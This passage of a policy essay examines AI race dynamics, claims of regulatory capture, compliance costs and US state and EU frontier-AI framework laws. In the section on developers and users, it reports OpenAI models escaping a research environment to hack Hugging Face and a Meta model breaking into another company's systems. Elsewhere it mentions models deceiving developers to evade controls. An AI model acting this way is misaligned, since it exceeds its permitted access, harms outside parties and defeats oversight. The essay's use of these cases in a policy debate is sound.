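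More knowledge about capabilities can also increase the danger, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. If *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster, while a leader that is far enough ahead chooses complete safety. A team therefore takes more risk when it knows a rival is close. However, when enmity is low and capabilities differ little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

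### Knowing the score and catching a cheat

This result seems to count against the openness that most common standards would require, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible.

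Both firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, holding back is stable and racing at full speed is not. In between, either behavior can last, much as in the example where a lone careless firm lost customers and staff. A firm may then hold back because it expects its rival to start racing if it races itself.

The expectation depends on the rival noticing the cheating. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the other firm can't see what the model can do. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before anyone responds, and in much of the middle range a long enough delay ends restraint. They suggest that an embedded evaluator who reports on internal progress could shorten the delay.

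The two findings can both be right because they concern different uses of information. Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, so all they can learn from each other is how close the race is. Firms in the later model can watch each other and respond. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find both effects in a race between states. Rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, but take more risks with safety if they learn they are close. Under a common standard, this is a reason to publish whether each company is complying, but to be more careful about publishing detailed rankings of unreleased models.

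In Fudenberg and Koh's high-danger case, self-interest would make a common standard unnecessary, but this depends on the trailing firm continuing to earn profits as long as there is no disaster. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where the winner takes nearly everything, a greater shared danger widens the range of conditions in which developers deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

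*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same trap when enough firms compete. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Nobody yet knows how much second place will be worth in AI. Several companies now earn large revenues at once, which looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, but most warnings about racing concern a later stage when one company might pull far ahead.

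### How far one company's restraint goes

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, which is the hope behind voluntary frameworks. But Anthropic has already dropped its promise to hold back unsafe models, so rivals now have less reason to rely on a promise enforced only by the company that made it.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much such restraint could achieve if it lasted. In the model, three companies progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a published scenario, so they are assumptions that the model does not test.

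If one of the three companies slows to the pace that would be best for all three jointly, the other two cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If a rule holds all three to that pace, the chance falls to 6%. One company's slowdown therefore achieves about 27% of the reduction in risk that the rule would.

The common rule in this comparison is extremely strict. For 69 months, companies would use only 0.06% of their computing power to make models more capable. It is easier to imagine a government imposing a common delay of at most a year, but the chance of catastrophe would then still be 47%.

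Gan separates two causes of the excessive speed. Each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger it adds, and each hopes to take the prize from the others. At a 75% chance of catastrophe, rivalry for the prize explains about 65% of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes. At 25%, rivalry explains 44% and the uncounted danger explains more. Because Gan set the strength of the rivalry to make the companies race at the assumed speed, these percentages can't show that real companies race this hard. They do suggest that less intense competition would leave part of the problem in place.

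### When care costs little

The argument assumes that safety work slows a company down. In the two-firm example, a firm gains from cutting corners only if doing so raises its chance of winning by more than eight percentage points, because the extra accident risk lowers its payoff by 8. If skipping a safeguard would raise the chance of winning by less than that, a self-interested firm will adopt the safeguard without any rule.

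Going first may also help companies less than they think. Askell and colleagues cite research on other industries, where later entrants often do better because they can copy the pioneer's work and know more about customers and regulation. They also expect buyers to value safer systems more, all else equal. Their analysis, however, focuses on pessimistic scenarios in which going first brings at least a moderate advantage.

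A common rule is therefore most useful for measures that burden the company and mainly protect outsiders. Examples include lengthy testing before release and bioweapon filters, although the filters cause more inconvenience than delay. Protection against theft is a mixed case, because a company already wants to keep its models from competitors but may not want to spend what it would take to stop a foreign intelligence service.

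### Leaders and laggards

Developers that are behind their competitors may be the most tempted to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Participants responded to the opponent's last choice, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Playing a game differs from making decisions on a company's board, but the pattern fits the incentive, since unsafe development offered a way to catch up.

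Falling behind doesn't always make a competitor take more risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states and find that the trailing one may leave a risky technology unused until it catches up, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the trailing state is not very capable. So a trailing competitor is probably most dangerous when it is capable and sees losing as a disaster.

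Weak finances make the problem worse. Suppose one firm in the example has only 50 to lose. An accident can't cost it more than that, so cutting corners adds just 2 to its expected accident costs instead of 8, and its gain rises from 22 to 28. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 56, which is more than the firm has, so a regulator would need the power to stop the release. Regulators may also need to enforce the same standard more closely on firms that have little to lose and a realistic chance of catching up.

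### How high to set the floor, and on what

Firms that agree on the need for a minimum standard will tend to want a low one. In the example, a common rule makes each firm 8 better off before the cost of complying, so both would accept a rule that costs each less than 8. The same reduction in risk is worth 88 per firm when harm to outsiders is included. A rule that costs each firm between 8 and 88 would therefore benefit society but leave both firms worse off than no rule. An industry writing its own standard would have good reason to limit the cost to about 8 per firm.

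A standard can also be too strict. Once the risk is down to 1%, halving it again is worth only 11 per firm, so a measure that did this at a cost of 20 would waste resources. These answers all depend on the assumed 2,000 in harm to outsiders. For the catastrophes that frontier developers worry about, nobody has a reliable figure for either the harm or its probability, so people who accept the case for a common minimum standard can still disagree enormously about how strict it should be.

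The floor's effect also depends on what it covers. Gan considers a rule that requires every company to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, but lets each choose its own speed. The companies respond by raising the share they spend on research from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows, because extra safety makes each month of delay less valuable to them. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. If the rule also sets a common limit on speed, the chance falls to 4%.

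Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight but sets no limit on the pace of development. Gan concludes that the accord could lower risk without slowing the race. The same would be true of most standards now under discussion, including those Bores and Wheeler propose. Neither asks for a limit on speed, which would demand far more of companies.

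## The case that common standards slow innovation and protect large firms

In his November essay, Amodei asks for a limit on speed, compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, dismissed the plan as obvious "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. At the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) described a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

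Critics use the word "capture" for several complaints that need separate answers. Some say that compliance has fixed costs, which are hardest on small firms. Others say that large firms design the rules to keep competitors out. Still others object that delay postpones real benefits, or that rules on the technology punish its developers for what users do. If Anthropic alone drafted a rule that was cheap to follow, only the complaint about who designs the rules would apply. A two-year approval queue would postpone benefits no matter who designed it.

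### Fixed costs and small firms

Sacks wrote that the plan creates "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a company sells a single family of models. He said it does not work at all for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are now building.

Most of the duties Anthropic has proposed involve work that grows little with a developer's number of customers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, covered developers would publish a safety framework, a system card for each high-risk model and a risk report at least every six months. They would also report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. A risk report, for example, takes about as long to write for a model with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million.

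Suppose a company needs two person-years of outside evaluation each year, about the size of the pilot at OpenAI that Apollo Research described, and two person-years of staff time to write the reports. At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, that costs $2 million a year.

| Annual revenue | $2 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% |
| $500 million | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% |

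Sacks is right that the burden falls more heavily on small firms. It is a thousand times heavier for the smallest firm than for the largest, and the smallest would have to give up four engineers to pay for it.

The $2 million figure is invented. The nearest official estimate comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission, which covered "high-risk" uses such as hiring software rather than frontier AI. It estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. The upper setup estimate is 3.3% of a year's revenue for a firm earning €10 million. Frontier rules would probably cost more because they require scarce outside experts and protection against well-resourced thieves, though companies would do some of that security work without a rule.

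The usual answer is to exempt small firms. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, would cover a model only if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The company must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. In the example, a firm at that revenue threshold would pay 0.4% of its revenue. The firm that would have paid 20% would pay nothing, as would nearly every business in Sacks's long tail.

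Sacks has focused on the compute threshold. An Anthropic-written bill was circulating in Congress in October, and in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he conceded that parts of it might make sense for companies truly at the frontier. But he warned that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his view that the threshold would cover developers well behind the leaders. The article associates the leaders' models with roughly 10²⁷ operations, but developers rarely publish these figures, so the real gap may be smaller.

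The word "eventually" in Sacks's post matters because computing gets cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold covers more companies every year. If a bill used only that threshold, his prediction would probably be right. If it also kept the June condition on revenue or research spending, most start-ups would not be covered. A new laboratory with famous founders might spend $1 billion on research before earning any revenue and be covered from the start, but $2 million would be 0.2% of that budget.

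The more an exemption protects small firms, the more it relies on those firms being harmless. Anthropic itself expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall. The Decoder reports that the company wants to review the criteria every year and eventually base them on what a model can do, which could bring quite small companies under the rule. VandeHei and Allen make a similar point in reply to Sacks, saying that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially ones that users can download and alter. Public funding for small firms' tests would help, because a law could then cover a dangerous small developer without bankrupting it.

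### What Europe's privacy law did

Most of the quantitative evidence that technology rules harm small firms comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It covers almost any organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It attributes the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR and finds that the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter the market, the paper estimates that the law would reduce both app use and consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay) by about a third in the long run. The loss is that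 large because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so the apps kept out of the market include some that would have become hits.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR began to apply. Relative to American ventures, European ventures had 17.6% fewer deals a week and raised 39.6% less in the average deal. The study covered only the first few months, when some investors may have been waiting. The comparison would also exaggerate the effect if money moved from Europe to America, because the same dollar would count as both a European loss and an American gain.

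These are large effects, and neither study set out to measure what people gained in privacy. But they are a poor guide to the effects of a rule with a $500 million revenue threshold. The GDPR applies to a student with a free app as well as to Google, and a student can easily abandon an app. Training a model above the 10²⁵ threshold costs millions of dollars in computing alone, so paperwork could deter far fewer people.

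The GDPR finding on investment may apply better to AI safety rules. Venture investors pay for the chance that a start-up becomes very large, so they have reason to care about rules that would apply only then. Reporting costs of 0.4% of revenue would hardly change the price they pay for a stake, but a government power to block a release might, because one decision could leave the company with nothing new to sell. The GDPR studies can't be used to estimate the size of that effect, since the GDPR has no comparable approval step for new products.

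Recent investment in AI lends little support to the objectors' case, though it doesn't refute it. California's frontier law took effect in January 2026. By August, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). That month, four senior Google researchers left to found Discovery Loop, with money from two venture firms and Alphabet (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). But a boom this big could hide substantial harm from the law, and founders with those reputations can raise money under almost any law.

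### Sacks and Amodei on capture

The charge of capture against Anthropic is that it uses fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily meet, leaving powerful AI to one company and the government. In August, the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast co-hosted by Sacks that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Kahn reports that Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense", and that Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not addressed it himself. Baker's account is hearsay and does not settle whether the charge is true.

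In a reply on X, Amodei rejected the idea that society must choose between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. He argued that AI concentrates power by its nature because better models need enormous amounts of computing. He thinks fair institutions can spread that power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than a mob does. He also said Anthropic tries to propose measures that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He pointed to California's SB 53, with its $500 million threshold, and to his preference for testing the most capable models more strictly than those behind them.

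Amodei slightly overstated the exemption when he said SB 53 does not cover smaller companies at all. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must still publish a short report on it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Very few smaller companies train models that large, so his main point still holds.

Sacks answered that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize". That describes the disagreement fairly, but it doesn't show that a particular rule would centralise AI, which depends on whose costs the rule would raise.

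The June thresholds seem more likely to burden Anthropic's large rivals than start-ups. Anthropic already publishes a framework, system cards and risk reports, and it has begun working with embedded evaluators, so its own proposal would cost it little extra. A large rival that does none of this would have to start. Any advantage to Anthropic would therefore be over other giants that have done less safety work. People who distrust Anthropic can call this raising rivals' costs, while supporters of a safety floor can say it is the floor's purpose. Both descriptions are accurate, so arguing about Anthropic's motives won't resolve the disagreement.

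A rule that limits the speed of development deserves more suspicion. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative column published in The Patriot Post in September, tells AI companies to stop pretending that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel". Competitors who agree to slow down restrict their output, as a cartel does. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a rule that binds everyone equally leaves the most capable competitor in front.

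Amodei answers that he would slow only the very best models and leave those catching up alone. But a challenger that caught up would presumably come under the same limit and then find it hard to pass the leaders. For a leader, that is worse than keeping its lead but better than losing it. I think this is the most plausible way the speed proposal could protect today's large firms, even if the people making the safety case are entirely sincere.

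The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airlines, as a warning. The Board did not approve a single new major carrier in 40 years. It decided who could fly which routes and at what fares, so existing airlines had an obvious reason to influence it. A licensing agency with wide discretion is easier for incumbents to turn to their advantage than a safety rule that any firm may satisfy, particularly if most of the people who understand the technology work for the companies the agency supervises.

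Some supporters of regulation also worry about capture. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei's comparison of METR with bank supervisors fails because the supervisors can call on serious government penalties. Noah (2026), in the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Sacks shares this suspicion but concludes that the government should do less, while Karpf and Noah conclude that it should do more without the companies' help.

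Anthropic has made that suspicion easier to hold. Its draft bill became public through a leak, and *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reported that the company was on the defensive. A company that thinks a law is in the public interest would do better to publish its draft before lobbying for it.

### What delay costs

Sacks calls a regulatory agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are notorious for their queues. Kahn quotes him predicting that such an agency would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China.

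The cost of delay, unlike that of paperwork, grows with the size of the firm. Suppose a new model would raise a company's revenue by 10% and a review holds it back for 30 days. The company loses about 0.8% of a year's revenue, whether it earns $10 million or $10 billion. A small firm may still suffer more, because it may have only a few months' cash.

The larger harm is to people who would have benefited from faster innovation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still wants to slow AI development, so there are people on both sides of the dispute who recognize its benefits.

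Whether a rule that delays AI saves lives overall depends on how long the delay is and how much the rule lowers the risk of catastrophe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose advanced AI would eventually save a million lives a year, and a rule postponed all of this by 60 days. About 164,000 people would die whom AI would have saved. If the rule protects against a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, it would have to lower the probability of that catastrophe by more than 0.16 percentage points to save more lives, on average, than are lost to the delay. If four generations of models were each delayed 60 days, one after another, the threshold would be 0.66 points.

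Someone who thinks the danger is real will find that test easy to meet. Sacks told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), and if he is right, almost no delay is justified. Assuming that everything slips by the full 60 days probably overstates the harm from delay in medicine, where a new drug spends years in trials after a person or machine has thought of it.

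The delays under discussion are fairly short. The voluntary review that the White House agreed with companies in August lasts up to 30 days. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, but they could still release the new model to customers during that time. Companies already delay their own work for similar periods. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after a security incident in July, and VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic put off training its next model by six weeks.

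The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) complains that under Amodei's plan regulators could stop a company from developing a model, even for internal use, because the company had not met an agency's standard. They would not have to show that the model posed an imminent danger. The column also doubts that the government understands these systems any better than their builders do. A statutory time limit would prevent a backlog of reviews, but it would not help a company that keeps failing a test with no clear standard for passing.

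*Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), an interview with a former Microsoft executive, extends the complaint to rule-making in general. Sinofsky argues that governments are hurrying to regulate AI before they understand it, and he criticises the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that a new technology should have to be proved safe before people may use it. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published the interview. The criticism applies well to a requirement for approval before release, but much less well to a requirement that companies publish their own test results, because that does not prevent them from releasing anything.

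Kahn replies to Sacks that many industries thrive under safety rules. San Francisco, for example, inspects its restaurants and has more than 3,000 of them. Kahn admits that chains comply more easily than family businesses do, but thinks the public is better off with food safety rules than without them. The example shows that thousands of small competitors can operate under safety rules. Still, restaurant inspections are cheap, inspectors know what to look for, and restaurants don't have to wait a month for permission to serve a new dish.

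### Developers and what users do

Sinofsky also argues that existing laws may already cover many of the risks people attribute to AI. Hacking, fraud and making biological weapons are crimes whatever tools the criminal uses. In August, he wrote in his newsletter, *Hardcore Software*, that AI changes the speed and scale of computer security without changing "the fundamental nature of the problem". On this view, the law should target the person who misuses a general tool rather than its maker.

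Sacks's position only partly supports this case. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he thinks developers are responsible for making AI safe, and he would rather hold them to that through product liability than through an approval regime. Product liability makes a company pay when a defect in its product injures someone. Depending on what courts count as a defect, it could make developers pay for much of the harm their users cause. Europe's strict liability rules, which start on 9 December, will soon provide some evidence. But as the two-firm example showed, liability deters only firms that have enough money to fear losing it.

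Sinofsky's position is reasonable for ordinary misuse. A fraudster who writes emails with a chatbot does limited harm each time, and the police can sometimes catch him. Sinofsky's position is much weaker for a biological attack, where punishment comes too late and may not deter the attacker. The developer can refuse the request beforehand, and is often the only one who can.

A law aimed only at users leaves nobody to prosecute when no user is guilty. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a security test, after a contractor's mistake gave the model internet access. No customer had asked for either attack.

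This objection is therefore a better argument for a narrow rule than for no rule. Anthropic's June proposal is fairly narrow, covering four categories of catastrophic risk: biology, cyberattack, loss of control and automated research. Its weak point is cyberattack, because the same model can help attack a school network or a national power grid, and legislators would have to define where ordinary crime ends and catastrophic risk begins.

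### Secret rules

Critics of common standards usually compare them with freedom from regulation, which American companies did not have in 2026. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and Kahn reports that the British government began studying how losing such models would hurt the country. In July Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, objected to Washington's abrupt use of export controls on Anthropic and OpenAI (Stan, 2026, *Brad Smith*). He called it "regulation without transparent or complete rules" (Nolan, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*).

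The August review had the same defect. The administration chose not to publish the framework, and Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed it. It reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk, but the source said officials had not clearly defined either term. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

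A published standard would be better for almost everyone outside the private negotiations. A buyer could see what a supplier had promised, an investor could estimate the cost of complying, and a start-up could find out whether the rule applied to it without knowing anyone at the White House. Secrecy also makes capture easier, because nobody else can see what the large firms asked for. Defeating a bill in Congress may therefore leave small firms with a worse kind of regulation. This doesn't show that a strict standard is better than a mild one, and Thierer would presumably prefer very little of either.

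### Exempt and still at a disadvantage

These replies are weakest against a complaint from developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The August framework appears to leave these models out. Nolan reports that some people thought this would help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. But some open-weight developers feared that if the government reviewed only closed models, customers might come to see those as "government-approved" and avoid the rest. Companies that work with open weights were also unsure whether they could submit a model for review.

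Something similar happened under the GDPR. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology suppliers used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. These changes had mostly faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising. The parallel is loose because the suppliers had their own duties under the GDPR, but the episode shows that nervous buyers can favour large suppliers even when no rule requires it.

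A cheap remedy would be to let exempt developers volunteer for the same tests, at public expense if they are small, and publish the results in the same form. That might remove most of the stigma for models that do well.

A standard that required filters that read each exchange would in effect forbid the most capable open-weight models, which are powerful enough to need safeguards. Anthropic relies most on such filters, and they work because its models run on computers that it or its partners control. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the filters, and the developer can't recall it or loosen and tighten its protections later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A standard that required only a low enough risk would allow a developer to achieve it another way, for instance by removing dangerous material before training.

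Amodei says he wants rules that allow open weights while addressing their particular risks. This is easy for models below the danger threshold. Above it, open-weight developers are at a disadvantage because of how they release their models, and legislators could remove that disadvantage entirely only by accepting more risk from open models than from closed ones.

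## Laws that make each company write and follow its own framework

A law can require every large developer to publish and follow a safety framework but let each company decide what its framework contains. California has done this since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The European Union has a more demanding version.

### Why regulate the plan

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). A regulator can tell a factory which equipment to install, limit the pollution it releases, or require its managers to study their own hazards, write a plan and carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer argue that requiring such plans suits industries where firms differ a lot and regulators find it hard to measure results. If all factories were alike, the same equipment might suit them all, and if inspectors could easily measure results,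 they could set a limit and let each firm find the cheapest way to meet it.

Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. A company that runs its model on its own computers can filter every exchange, but one that releases its model's weights can't. Nobody can measure the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, and Anthropic struggled even to decide whether its own model had crossed a weapons threshold. Companies usually know more about these questions than any agency does, so defenders of planning rules want the law to make companies use that knowledge.

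AI regulators lack checks that are available in food safety, one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples. A food plant has to identify and control the points where contamination can enter, but an inspector can also test the meat, and regulators can learn that a plan has failed when customers get sick. An AI company's plan could look adequate for years only because nobody had seriously tried to build a weapon with its model. Coglianese and Lazer also acknowledge that "good management" is ambiguous, and they expect regulators to be involved at more stages of a firm's work than under other kinds of rule, whereas the American state laws give regulators much less to do.

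### California's ten topics

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis called the successor bill, SB 53, "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights, and the dangers of models it uses internally. The law doesn't set the thresholds or the safeguards that should follow when a model reaches them. A company could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessments by explaining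 that it seldom uses them.

A large developer that releases a new model must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework.

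SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". An attack on a power grid in which a hacker directed the model step by step would therefore seem to fall outside the definition.

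Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But few events count. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, nobody was injured, so OpenAI would have had to report the hack only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

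### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explained that it would have barred developers from releasing models they found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

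The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the first version and replaced it with a close copy of California's law. Hochul had complained that the bill was vague, but the legislature removed the vague ban on unreasonably risky releases instead of making it precise.

New York went beyond California in some ways. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle the ten topics, and they have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which the developers pay for, can require further reports. No large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers ownership and contact details, and the act doesn't give the office a licensing body's power to refuse one because a model is dangerous.

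The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a company follows its framework. Illinois added one in SB 315, which requires companies to hire an independent auditor every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start in January 2028.

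The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see unredacted documents and requires it to report whether the company has "substantially complied". The report must explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.

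Akerman compares this to American securities law, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. The comparison fits, but investors who misjudge a company mostly lose their own money, while people harmed by a dangerous model may never have heard of the company's framework.

### Europe's "state-of-the-art" test

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

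Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* promise a "state-of-the-art" framework that keeps systemic risks "acceptable". Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them. It must also describe the safeguards it would need at each level of risk and estimate when its models will reach the next level. If a risk isn't acceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again. Whenever it changes the framework, it must log how and why.

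In guidance on writing such a framework, METR (2025) interprets "state-of-the-art" as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. On that reading, a safeguard that leading companies adopt voluntarily can become one that others must match. This would give legal support to a race to the top and let the minimum rise without a new law.

However, the state of the art may be poor. The best framework that Stelling and colleagues graded scored only 34%, so a company could match its best rival and still be far behind banks or nuclear operators. European technical standards may eventually define "state of the art" more precisely.

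The code is also stricter about reporting incidents. Companies have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The theft of a model's weights counts as a breach even if nobody is hurt.

Signing is optional, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the AI Act and show the Commission how it does so.

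| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
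| **What they write** | Framework on ten topics, with a report for each model | Same, "in detail" | Same as California, plus an annual outside audit | State-of-the-art framework, with a report for each model |
| **Time to report an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
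| **Is a weak framework a breach?** | No, if it covers the ten topics | Only if it lacks detail | No, though the auditor assesses internal controls | Yes, if it falls below the state of the art or accepts too much risk |

The penalties in the three state laws apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that broke its duty to report an incident would not face them.

### A broken promise and an empty one

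Suppose a company called Ash promises to give outside testers twelve weeks with every new model before release, while its rival, Birch, promises to "consider external input where appropriate". Ash rushes a release and gives its testers ten weeks. Birch spends an afternoon considering external input and hires no testers.

California could fine Ash up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but not Birch, which did what it promised. New York could act against Birch only if its framework lacked detail, and Birch could fix that by describing at length how it decides when outside input is appropriate. In Illinois, an auditor would report Ash's missing two weeks and probably find that Birch had complied, though it might criticise Birch's internal controls. Under the EU code, the Commission could pursue both companies, Ash for failing to carry out its framework and Birch for falling short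 of what careful companies do.

The state laws thus penalise the company that did ten weeks of testing and spare the one that did none. Ash's lawyers would sensibly advise it to promise less next year. State law would allow that as long as Ash published the new text and a justification within 30 days, and none of the three laws requires the justification to be a good one.

A company can also keep its ambitious promises out of the document the state enforces by putting them in a separate voluntary policy like Anthropic's. The ban on misleading statements limits this tactic somewhat, because it covers what a company says anywhere about how it manages catastrophic risk. But it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, and a company that later changes its mind hasn't necessarily lied.

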